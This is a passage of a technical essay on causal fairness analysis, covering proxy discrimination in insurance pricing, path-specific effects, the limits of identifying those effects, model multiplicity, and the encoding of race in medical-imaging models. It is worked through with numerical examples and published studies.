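The arrows matter because observing a value is different from setting it. Tschantz explains that learning someone's postcode also gives information about everything associated with it, whereas assigning the postcode breaks those associations. Statisticians write P(Y | X = 1) for observing and P(Y | do(X = 1)) for setting. In a diagram, do(X = 1) means deleting every arrow into X, fixing its value at 1 and recalculating its descendants. An analyst measuring influence changes only the postcode in the model's input. Intervening on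 the postcode in the diagram means that the customer actually moves house, which may change other inputs too.

In case III, the expected loss is 100 + 30X + 20A. Suppose the groups are religions, and members of group 1 have higher losses because they drive further to worship. Postcode and religion then each have an arrow to the loss, but there are at least three ways to connect them to each other:

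- Religion affects address (A → X). Half of the customers belong to group 1, and landlords steer 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 into postcode 1.
- Address affects religion (X → A). Half of the customers live in postcode 1, and 80% of people there join group 1, compared with 20% in postcode 0.
- Both have a shared cause (A ← U → X). Family background, U, has two equally common values that nobody recorded. Religion and address each match it with a probability of 0.89, so they match each other for about 80% of people.

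All three diagrams produce the same data, however many customers the insurer has. They disagree about what would happen if something changed.

| Average effect in case III | Religion affects address | Address affects religion | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the loss, of moving to postcode 1 | 30 | 42 | 30 |
| On the loss, of belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 | 38 | 20 | 20 |
| On the attribute-blind price, of belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 | 25.2 | 0 | 0 |

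If religion affects address, belonging to group 1 raises the expected loss by 20 directly and by another 0.6 × 30 = 18 because members more often live in postcode 1. Membership also raises the blind price by 0.6 × 42 = 25.2. In the other two diagrams, people would live in the same place whatever their religion, so religion has no effect on the blind price, although the gap in blind price between the groups is still 25.2. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes a similar insurance case, in which a price based on people's driving records correlates with their religion only because of earlier causes.

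The corrected price differs by 30 between postcodes, which equals the causal effect of moving house (first row of the table) in two of the diagrams. If address affects religion, however, moving to postcode 1 leads some people to change religion and drive further, so the effect of moving is 42. The extra 12, which counts as a proxy effect, is then a real consequence of the address.

A group can also matter to a prediction without having any effect on losses. In an example from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that cannot observe aggressiveness and charges more for red cars therefore penalises them for their taste. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives a version with numbers:

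engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness
accident risk = 20 × aggressiveness.

Combining the equations gives accident risk = 2.5 × engine power − 7.5 × gender. A model that receives only engine power treats drivers with gender = 1 as more aggressive than they are. A model that also receives gender can subtract 7.5 for them, so leaving out the protected attribute creates the unfairness here.

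### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, offer two ways to decide which causal paths are objectionable. The sceptical way is to treat every directed path from the protected attribute to the prediction as suspect unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which the attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory.

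One example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were more likely than women to get in. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they were slightly more likely than men to get in. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the path from gender through department to admission is acceptable, and only the direct arrow from gender to admission needs investigating.

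The benevolent way accepts every path except those that pass through a *proxy*. A proxy is a descendant of A that the analyst labels as one, ideally something observable that correlates strongly with A and should not affect the prediction. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination based on X if, for all values x and x′,

P(R | do(X = x)) = P(R | do(X = x′)).

In other words, setting the proxy to a different value must not change the distribution of predictions.

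Postcode is a descendant of religion only in the diagram where religion affects address. In the other two diagrams, it cannot be a proxy by this definition, although it reveals religion equally well. In the diagram where it can be a proxy, moving house changes the price by 50, 30 and 42 in cases I, II and III, so all three insurers fail the test, including the one in case I, whose proxy effect is zero. The test measures the influence of a feature the analyst has already judged unacceptable, including any influence through its descendants.

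Those descendants can make removing the feature ineffective. Suppose religion affects address, postcode 1 has no railway station, and the insurer also uses annual mileage M, in thousands of kilometres:

M = 5 + A + 2X + random variation
price = 30X + 10M.

Moving to postcode 1 raises the price by 30 directly and by 20 through extra mileage. If the insurer drops postcode (X) and charges 10 times mileage (10M), the price still rises by 20. To pass the test, it has to keep postcode as an input and charge 10M − 20X, which cancels the effect. Kilbertus and colleagues derive this rule for linear models in general. They warn that the correction must be calculated from the proxy's causal effect. A simple regression of mileage on postcode would give a slope of 2.6 instead of 2, because it would include some of the difference in mileage between religions.

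The cancelled price gives residents of postcode 1 a discount even though their driving exposes them to more accidents. This makes sense only if the insurer should ignore every effect of the address. An insurer that accepts mileage as a resolving variable would want to keep the full effect of mileage on the price.

### Adding up the paths

A finer method judges each path separately instead of labelling whole variables. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along particular causal paths. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. For the mileage example, with the original price of 30X + 10M, the paths are:

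| Path from religion to price | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Religion → postcode → price | 0.6 × 30 | 18 |
| Religion → mileage → price | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| Religion → postcode → mileage → price | 0.6 × 2 × 10 | 12 |

The total effect of religion on price is 40. An insurer that accepts mileage as a reason for higher prices would permit the two paths through mileage, worth 22, and forbid the remaining 18. A critic who objects to any consequence of where landlords let people live would forbid both paths through postcode, worth 30, and permit the remaining 10. They agree on the diagram and every coefficient but disagree about the path through both postcode and mileage, worth 12.

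Multiplying the effects along a path is not enough when the effect of one variable depends on another. The analyst then has to calculate what the price would be if the attribute changed along one path but not the others. For example, the calculation might combine the address a person would have had in the other group with their actual mileage. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) does this for university admissions by changing an applicant's race and letting the change affect the decision only through their test score.

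Many studies use a coarser split into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect bypasses all the recorded variables between the attribute and the outcome, the indirect effect passes through them, and the spurious effect comes from causes that the attribute and the outcome share. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that a single figure for the indirect effect can still mix fair and unfair paths.

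### Car insurance in Québec and government pay

*A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses data on about 768,000 vehicles that an insurer covered in Québec in 2016 and 2017. The paper treats a low credit score as a sign of economic hardship and examines what would happen if insurers could not use it. About 40% of the sample had low scores. Claims for the damage under study averaged about 190 Canadian dollars a year.

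They estimated several prices from 16 other features and used the Wasserstein distance to measure the gap between the premiums of people with low and high scores. This distance measures how far one group's premiums would have to shift to match the other's.

| Price | Distance between the groups' premiums (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Uses the credit score | 116.9 |
| Leaves it out | 62.7 |
| Controls for it (the corrected price) | 49.9 |
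| Makes the groups' premiums as similar as possible | 0.9 |

Controlling for the score, rather than leaving it out, reduced the distance by about a fifth. The proxy effects varied across customers. If a rule only required insurers to leave the score out, most customers would get a modest discount, but a minority could pay 15–30% too much.

Whether the remaining distance of 49.9 is objectionable depends on the causal diagram. The most important feature was the main driver's years of experience, which correlated strongly with the credit score. If hardship makes people get a licence later, experience is a descendant of hardship, and part of the distance is an effect of being poor. If instead young people tend to have both little driving experience and low scores, age is a shared cause, but the corrected price is the same in both cases.

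Côté and colleagues assume that no unrecorded cause distorts their estimates. They illustrate the problem with a diagram in which income affects both credit history and claims, but the insurer does not observe income. To estimate how much the model of car adds to claims, the insurer would then have to control for income or credit history. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs of this kind to formally define direct and indirect discrimination in insurance.

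*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) splits a gender pay gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects. In 2018 census data on US government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The estimated direct effect of gender was $9,980, with a margin of error of $1,049. The indirect effect, through family status, education and type of work, was $5,126. The spurious effect, through age, race and nationality, was about $1,700 in magnitude. The three estimates do not add up exactly to the gap.

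An analyst who accepts family status, education and type of work as reasons for pay differences would object only to the direct effect, while one who rejects them would also object to the $5,126. The direct effect includes every path that the data do not record, such as a difference in relevant experience that the census did not ask about, so the estimate does not support Plečko and Bareinboim's reading of it as evidence of disparate treatment.

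### Can race be a cause?

One objection to diagrams with an arrow out of race or sex is that nobody can intervene on these attributes. An experimenter can assign people to take a drug but not to be of another race. It is also unclear whether changing a person's race would mean changing their skin colour, their parents or the place where they grew up. The problem is most serious for questions about individuals, such as whether a woman would pay the same premium if she were a man. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) estimates effects of this kind and notes that there has been little work on them in insurance.

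Kilbertus and colleagues agree that interventions on a protected attribute are hard to make sense of and impossible to randomise. They reply that an analyst can intervene on its proxies instead, such as names, appearance or the languages people speak at home. An auditor can change the name on a job application and see whether the result changes, without imagining the applicant as a different person.

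This reply is convincing for testing a decision but not for defining a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be a descendant of the protected attribute, so the analyst still has to draw an arrow from race to the name. Path-specific effects depend on that arrow even more, because every path starts with it.

Another reply is to define the attribute more narrowly, for instance as the race that a landlord perceives, which an experimenter can vary. But the narrower definition leaves out older influences, such as where the person's grandparents could buy a house, and these may be what critics of postcode pricing object to.

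### Choosing the arrows and the labels

An analyst cannot tell from any data set which of the three postcode diagrams is correct. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that no test based only on the joint distribution of attributes, features, outcomes and predictions can always detect an unresolved path, even if the analyst has already named the resolving variables and the predictor is as accurate as possible.

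Data and timing can still rule out some diagrams. Postcode and religion correlate in the example, so a diagram that leaves them unconnected is wrong. A person's current address cannot affect the race recorded at their birth, although it could affect a religion they adopt later. An analyst may also not need to specify every arrow. Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into confounders and those that the attribute affects, and leave the arrows within each set unspecified.

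An analyst who doesn't draw a diagram still makes causal assumptions. For example, an actuary who interprets the corrected price as the risk due to the address alone has assumed that address does not affect religion.

People who agree on the arrows can still disagree about which paths are acceptable. In a hiring example from Plečko and Bareinboim, women do better than men of the same age on an accountancy test, and older candidates do better than younger ones. Women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. The two effects, of 14 percentage points each, cancel out, and men and women get jobs at the same rate. The disadvantage women face from being younger may be acceptable if they leave because they prefer other careers, but it looks unfair if employers drive them out, even though the numbers are the same in both cases.

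Labelling a variable "resolving" is a moral judgement, like the decision to exempt gang membership in the Chicago model. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes such judgements as central to the proposal. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the mathematics does not make the choice, but it also means that a company can pass its own audit by labelling enough variables resolving. An outside reviewer therefore needs to see the labels and the reasons for them, as well as the result.

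### When people disagree about the diagram

An analyst can repeat the calculation under each plausible diagram. In case III, the effect of religion on the blind price is 25.2 if religion affects address and zero otherwise. Moving to postcode 1 raises the expected loss by between 30 and 42. The claim that postcode 1 raises losses therefore holds under all three diagrams, but the claim that religion raises prices holds only if religion affects address.

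Even a single diagram may leave an effect undetermined, especially if it contains unrecorded causes. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that this becomes more likely as the analyst asks about smaller groups or individuals. When an effect is undetermined, the analyst can calculate bounds, the smallest and largest effects compatible with both the data and the diagram.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) combines the two approaches. The software infers a set of candidate diagrams from the data, and the analyst removes those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining diagram, the method samples many possible versions of the hidden causes and equations that fit the data, and calculates the effect in each. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious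 effects.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The chosen diagram had no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero by assumption. The whole difference therefore counted as spurious, with an interval of 23 to 28 points. For age, the interval for the spurious effect ran from −26 to 32 points, so even its direction was unclear.

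It is easy to read too much into the narrow interval for race, because it assumes the diagram is correct. Rho and colleagues introduce the method with a different diagram, in which biased judges create an arrow from race to criminal record. With that arrow, some of the 25 points could become an indirect effect. They also warn that the results would have been entirely different if they had compared Hispanic defendants, rather than African-American defendants, with everyone else.

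They argue that the spurious difference is still unfair, since an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against African Americans. On that view, a difference can be objectionable even if race does not cause it, and a test that checks only directed paths from race would miss it.

When several diagrams remain, their method weights them equally and reports an average and an interval. For the three postcode diagrams, the average effect of religion on the blind price would be 8.4, which is wrong under all three. Reporting each diagram's result next to the assumption that produces it is more informative.

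## When the proxy effect cannot be separated

Analysts who agree on a causal diagram may still be unable to separate a direct effect from a proxy effect. The data may contain too few of the people whose losses are needed to distinguish the two, or the recorded outcome may be wrong. Sometimes more than one way to split the effect is defensible. Software usually produces a number even in these cases, so analysts need to know the warning signs.

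### Too few people in the unusual combinations

Re-estimation works in the two-postcode example because a fifth of each group lives where the other group is the majority. These people's losses show whether risk depends on the postcode or the group. Suppose segregation is stronger, so that 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 live in postcode 1. The three insurers' attribute-blind prices are now almost the same. The price gap between the postcodes is 50 in case I, 49 in case II and 49.6 in case III, but the proxy effects are 0, 49 and 19.6.

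To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to estimate γ, the difference in expected loss between the groups within a postcode. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE(γ) = σ / √(n × Var(A) × (1 − ρ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of losses around their expected value, n is the number of records, and ρ is the correlation between postcode and group. Var(A) is ¼ for two equal groups. Most customers claim nothing in a given year and a few claim thousands, so suppose σ is 500.

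| Share of group 1 and group 0 in postcode 1 | 80% and 20% | 99% and 1% | 100% and 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of postcode and group | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Customers outside their group's usual postcode, per 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Standard error of γ with 10,000 records | 12.5 | about 50 | undefined |
| Records needed for a standard error of 5 | 62,500 | about 1 million | no number is enough |

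In case III, γ is 20. At a correlation of 0.98, a 95% interval around a correct estimate would run from about −78 to 118, which includes the values for case I (0) and case II (50). Even at a correlation of 0.6, the interval would run from about −5 to 45, which excludes the value for case II but still includes the value for case I. The estimate would not be statistically significant at either correlation, and an analyst who took this to mean "no proxying" would be wrong.

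One warning sign is that the total is estimated precisely but its parts are not. With 10,000 records, the standard error of the overall difference between the postcodes is about 10 at either correlation. Another warning sign is that a few records can change the result. At a correlation of 0.98, each postcode has only about 50 customers from its smaller group. If one group 1 customer in postcode 0 made a claim of 5,000, the estimate of γ would rise by about 50, enough to make case I look like case II.

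An analyst can check for overlap between two postcodes by counting the people in each combination of postcode and group. When there are many features, it is easier to train a classifier to predict the group from them and look for people whose predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. Few or no people from the other group have similar features to theirs, so the data lack overlap there.

At a correlation of 1, cases I, II and III fit the data equally well, but the software's output may not show this. Ordinary regression has no unique solution, so many packages drop one of the two columns. If the package drops the group, the whole difference of 50 looks like a direct effect of the postcode, and if it drops the postcode, none of it does. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, gives each column about 25. A neural network will predict a loss for members of group 0 in postcode 1, although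 no such customer exists.

### Equally accurate models

Even with enough overlap, an analyst can get an answer that holds for only one fitted model. Models with almost the same accuracy can rely on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary tuning, random seeds and restrictions on features already generate many such models.

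Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a set tolerance of a reference model's. They call this range model class reliance. To measure one model's reliance, they shuffle the feature's values and divide the new error by the original error, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles.

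Fisher and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS. Its formula is secret, so they fitted models to predict the violent reoffending scores it gave 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reference model's reliance on race and sex together was 1.09, but across the good models it ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. It also leaves out any proxying through prior offences, which they classed as admissible. They acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions can stand in for race where arrest rates are unequal.

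The choice of model type affects the range too. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) examined a set of near-optimal decision trees and a mixed set of models, including boosted trees and neural networks, whose error was within 5% of the best. In the COMPAS data, the importance of two yes-or-no features about prior offences ran from 0 to 1 across the decision trees, where 1 marks a model's most important feature. One of these features had an importance near 0 or near 1 in most trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most of the mixed set. An auditor who examined only one tree could report that this feature was irrelevant or that it was the most important, depending on the tree.

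Models that weight features differently can still make similar predictions about individuals. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk-assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Similarly accurate models with different weights agreed on individual predictions much more often than in the theoretical worst case. This is reassuring for prisoners who worry about arbitrary scores, but it doesn't show whether a feature is a proxy, because models can make identical predictions on different grounds. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. It also warns that different importance scores don't prove that two models work differently.

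Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the split between direct and proxy effects. In case III with the original postcodes, leaving out the group raises the mean squared error by 64, which is 0.03% of the 250,000 contributed by chance variation in losses. A tolerance of 5% would therefore admit the models with and without the group, as well as those for cases I and II. Yet 62,500 records are enough to tell the three cases apart, so a wide range of reliance may reflect a loose tolerance more than a lack of information in the data.

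Multiplicity matters for the proxy effect because that effect depends partly on the analyst's own model of losses for each group. It doesn't affect a feature's influence in a model already in use, which an auditor can query directly. To estimate the proxy effect, the analyst should fit several types of model with different random seeds, discard those that predict badly for any group within a postcode, and report the range of results from the rest. Averaging can make the result more stable, but if half the models give a proxy effect of 0 and half give 50, the average of 25 matches none of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a method that estimates how a feature's importance varies across good models and altered versions of the data.

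### Features that do two jobs

A postcode can indicate both the risk of theft or collisions and the ethnicity of the people who live there. Case III shows that this alone doesn't prevent the analyst from separating the proxy effect from the risk effect. Separating them is difficult when the analyst knows the ethnic make-up of each postcode but not each customer's ethnicity, as is usual in insurance.

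In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator. Insurers do not record ethnicity, so the researchers matched each postcode to census figures for an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They controlled for the insurer's expected claims cost, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and policy details. In Luton, where 43% of residents come from minority ethnic backgrounds, the average premium was £627. The difference in premium associated with ethnicity there was almost £300 before these controls and £28 after. The remaining difference was £13 in Bradford and £4 in Ipswich. The researchers "cannot be certain" what causes these differences, but suggest operating costs or risks missing from the expected claims cost.

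The £28 is not an estimate of the proxy effect, because insurers calculate expected claims costs with their own models, which can use postcode as a proxy. In case II, the insurer expects losses of 140 in postcode 1 and charges 140, so no price difference remains after controlling for expected cost. The same is true in cases I and III. The method can detect prices that exceed expected cost, but it could return zero however much proxying went into that cost.

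Barakov and colleagues also tried to use actual claims, but 53% of the values were missing or zero, which made an ordinary regression unworkable. Even complete claims records would not have separated the proxy effect without each customer's ethnicity, because average losses in postcode 1 really are 140 in case II. Census shares give everyone in an area the same value, so a model with a separate baseline for each area could not estimate the effect of ethnicity at all. The FCA model instead treats unrecorded differences between areas as random, but this removes their influence only if they are unrelated to ethnic make-up, which is itself in doubt.

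American home insurance has the same problem. *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, compared 216,151 quotes for identical homes, owners and policies in different locations. Quotes were 16% higher in mostly Black zip codes than in mostly white ones, and 30% higher in mostly Hispanic ones. After controls for environmental risk, the age and density of housing, and the frequency and size of claims, the differences fell to 10% and 11%.

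Zip code clearly carries information about both race and risk here. Black zip codes average 1,518 homes per square mile and white ones 471, according to figures the Consumer Federation of America published with the report. About 7.9% of policies in Black zip codes lead to a claim, compared with 5.5% in white ones, although the average claim is smaller. The organisation notes that its method does not prove a causal link. The remaining 10% may include pricing unrelated to proxies, and it leaves out any proxying through local claims, as in case II.

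Length of credit history also both predicts default and acts as a proxy for age. Because a person's age limits the length of their history, some combinations of the two are missing from the whole population, not just from a particular sample. Calculating a corrected prediction for someone with a 20-year history requires the default rate of 25-year-olds with 20-year histories, and there are none. Refitting a credit model with controls for age, as the Federal Reserve did for the age of accounts, still gives a weight for the longest histories, but that weight is estimated entirely from older people. The analyst can compare age groups only at history lengths found in both.

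### Missing causes and biased outcomes

A split can change when the analyst adds another cause of the outcome. ProPublica describes two studies from 1998 that reached different conclusions about race and insurance prices. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners found higher premiums in zip codes with larger minority populations after controlling for factors related to risk, but noted that it had no risk data by zip code. Researchers at the University of South Carolina had insurers' losses by zip code in Missouri and found no evidence of racial discrimination. The studies covered different places, so the loss data may not explain the whole disagreement.

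No test on the existing records can show that every important cause is present, but an analyst can calculate how strong a missing cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Under the omitted-variable formula, leaving out a cause changes the estimated effect of the group within a postcode by that cause's effect on losses multiplied by the difference between the groups in that cause.

In case III, group 1 costs 20 more within a postcode. If every 1,000 kilometres of driving adds 10 to the expected loss, mileage could explain the whole difference only if group 1 drove 2,000 kilometres more a year. If a survey showed that the difference in mileage was at most 500 kilometres, mileage could explain at most 5 of the 20. If mileage explained all 20, an insurer that recorded mileage would not need to infer it from postcode, and postcode's proxy effect of 12 would disappear.

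The outcome may also be a poor measure of what the model is supposed to predict. Singh and Castillo note that COMPAS and OASys, a British tool, use new arrests to measure reoffending, although arrest rates often differ between groups. Even a return to prison can mislead, because some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence. To separate these cases, Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a labelling algorithm and refined it with specialists until its labels matched the specialists' labels.

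Arrest data are especially misleading when a feature and the outcome contain the same error. Heavier policing of a district raises its residents' past arrests as well as their new ones, so re-estimation yields a direct effect of past arrests even if people everywhere offend equally often. Repeating the split with another outcome, such as convictions, is a useful check. If the result changes a lot, at least one of the outcomes is unreliable for this purpose, but both may share the error even if it doesn't, since a conviction usually begins with an arrest.

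### Splits that depend on the order

When the effect of the feature differs between groups, even unlimited, accurate data do not settle the split. For the insurer whose expected loss is 100 + 30X in group 0 and 120 + 50X in group 1, the proxy effect was 24 or 12, depending on whether the analyst changed the risk or the mix of groups first. The difference of 12 arises only when both change, and equals the extra effect of postcode in group 1 (20) multiplied by the difference in the mix (0.6). Averaging the results from the two orders is a convention for dividing this joint part and does not improve the estimate of it. The analyst can detect the problem by calculating the split in both orders, and can then report the joint part separately.

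Barakov and colleagues found such an interaction in the FCA data. The effect of an area's minority share on premiums was about 10 percentage points smaller in urban areas than in rural ones. Someone comparing a rural, mostly white area with an urban, more diverse one would therefore attribute a different amount of the premium difference to ethnicity depending on whether they changed minority share or urban location first.

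The order in which the analyst adds features also matters when several features reveal the group together. Suppose the expected loss is 100 + 50A, and the insurer can use the two yes-or-no features that identify the group only in combination. It charges everyone 125 if it uses neither feature or only one, and charges 100 or 150, depending on the group, if it uses both. The analyst then credits the whole proxy effect to whichever feature was added second, although neither could have produced it alone. For a combination as large as the 58-input proxy in the crime data, reporting one proxy effect for the whole set makes more sense.

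### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to measure the cause that the feature may stand in for. Suppose postcode and group coincide completely, and losses average 100 in postcode 0 and 150 in postcode 1. The insurer then obtains theft records by street. High-theft streets hold 10% of the cars in postcode 0 and 60% of those in postcode 1, and cars on them cost 60 more in both postcodes. Theft therefore accounts for 0.5 × 60 = 30 of the 50 difference, leaving 20 that could still come from the place or the group. Such data are often incomplete. Barakov and colleagues added crime, accidents and deprivation to their model, but the effect was limited, partly because the data were sparse. The Consumer Federation of America had no claims data for 23% of zip codes and had to estimate the missing values.

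Experiments can isolate a feature's influence even without access to the model. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes a University of Bristol study that obtained more than 1,000 car-insurance quotes for the same 40-year-old woman and five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Drivers in more deprived areas faced prices 15–20% higher. A similar experiment on the three insurers would find differences of 50, 30 and 42 but would not show why they arose. To find out whether the place itself causes losses, a researcher would have to assign people to homes at random, which is rarely possible. More practically, a lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. This provides outcomes for combinations of features that its past decisions excluded, though not for combinations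 that cannot exist.

Pooling records from several companies or years helps when the unusual combinations are rare but not absent. At a correlation of 0.98, an analyst needs about a million randomly chosen records for a standard error of 5, but only 40,000 if they include 10,000 from each combination of postcode and group. Finding those 40,000 would still require a pool of about two million customers. Pooling also assumes that the group has the same effect on losses everywhere. If members of group 1 drive further to worship in one region than in another, a precise estimate from one region may be wrong for the other. More records also do not correct a biased outcome. In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, a shortage of training records from the disadvantaged group did less harm than biased outcomes combined with strong proxies.

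If no better data are available, the analyst can calculate bounds. When postcode and group coincide and losses differ by 50, the records alone allow any split, including a direct postcode effect of 80 and a proxy effect of −30. If the analyst assumes that neither effect is negative, both must lie between 0 and 50. Evidence from a similar region that the group adds between 10 and 30 would narrow the proxy effect to that range. The analyst should state the assumption behind each step so that others can dispute it.

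Bounds can also be wrong. Fisher and colleagues simulated increasingly non-linear outcomes and analysed them with linear models. Their ranges remained reliable up to moderate non-linearity, by which point standard intervals had begun to fail, but the ranges were typically two to four times as wide as those intervals. With stronger non-linearity both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the errors worse by narrowing the ranges and intervals around a biased estimate.

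When the bounds are too wide to be useful, the analyst can validly report that the proxy effect is "not identifiable from these data". The report should also include what the data show, why the effects cannot be separated, and what would make it possible to separate them. For the insurer with 99% segregation and 10,000 records, the analyst could report that prices differ by about 50 between the postcodes, that only 100 customers live outside their group's usual postcode, and that the proxy effect could be anywhere from 0 to 50 if neither effect is negative. A million records would narrow the estimate to within about 10 either way.

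## Images and text, where the proxy is not a single column

An auditor who suspects that postcode is a proxy can change the postcode and rerun the model. A chest X-ray has no equivalent column to change, since no single pixel reveals a patient's race, though thousands together might. Application letters are similarly hard to test, because a writer's style can reveal much more about a protected attribute than any one word.

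Weerts and colleagues explain why saliency maps, a common tool, don't solve this. A saliency map marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. If it highlights a face, the model may be responding to skin colour or to something else in the same pixels. Testing for skin colour would require pairs of images that differ only in skin colour.

Researchers therefore often look inside the network. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer combines those numbers into a prediction. A proxy would be a pattern in the representation. The pattern has capacity if someone can infer the protected attribute from it, and influence if changing the pattern changes the prediction.

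In an invented example, a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers: h₁, which measures fluid in the lungs, and h₂, which is 1 for patients in group 1 and 0 for others. The disease score is 3h₁ + wh₂. If w = 0, group membership has no effect on the score. If w = −0.5, patients in group 1 score 0.5 lower than others with the same amount of fluid, and doctors who use the same cut-off for everyone will miss more disease in group 1. An auditor can read the group from h₂ in both cases, so to tell them apart, the auditor has to change h₂ and check whether the score changes.

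### Recognising race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On data from sources not used in training, the AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers could not find a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65, while the X-ray networks exceeded 0.95. The networks still reached 0.74–0.80 after the researchers added noise to the images and 0.64–0.72 after they blurred them. The networks were usually almost as accurate with one ninth of an image as with the whole, so a hospital could not remove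 the signal by covering up one region.

Other kinds of scan may reveal less about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that AI models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos across institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate, did not transfer well between institutions, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the position from which technicians take an X-ray contributes a lot to race prediction.

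Gichoya and colleagues had trained these networks specifically to predict race. To test whether a diagnostic model also learns racial cues, they froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and they concluded that diagnostic models probably learn racial cues and use them in their decisions.

### Why reading race out does not show use

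*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) argued that this conclusion does not follow. Predicting disease and predicting race may require the same representation but different weights on its numbers, as in the example with w = 0. A new last layer can then predict race even though race is irrelevant to the disease score. The test gives the same positive result when the two predictions are linked.

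They repeated the test with four networks on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The table shows how well a new last layer identified each racial group.

| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC, white | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only, to detect disease | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
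| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned to associate race with disease. Race could still be predicted from its representation as accurately as from the diagnostic network's. The X-rays themselves contain information about race, and even random processing preserves much of it.

Glocker and colleagues then trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the AUC they obtained from the disease-only network, which suggests that the disease-only network encoded race much less strongly than it could have. In the joint network, the patterns that best separated ill from healthy patients were largely unrelated to those that separated racial groups.

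Glocker and colleagues also found that the models wrongly labelled Black patients "no finding" more often than the 20% target rate, by 3 percentage points in one data set and 5 in another. Most of this disparity disappeared when they resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease rates, but the models remained worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak use of it.

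Other researchers still treat encoding as a cause of unequal performance. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied the frozen-network test to X-rays, eye images and skin images, found demographic information in all of them, and linked it to performance gaps between groups, although the test alone cannot establish that link.

### Removing the information

The new last layer in these tests is an example of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing what a probe finds and measuring how the model's output changes. The analyst trains a linear probe, whose weights define a direction w in the representation h. With w scaled to length 1, the analyst subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

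h̃ = h − (w·h)w.

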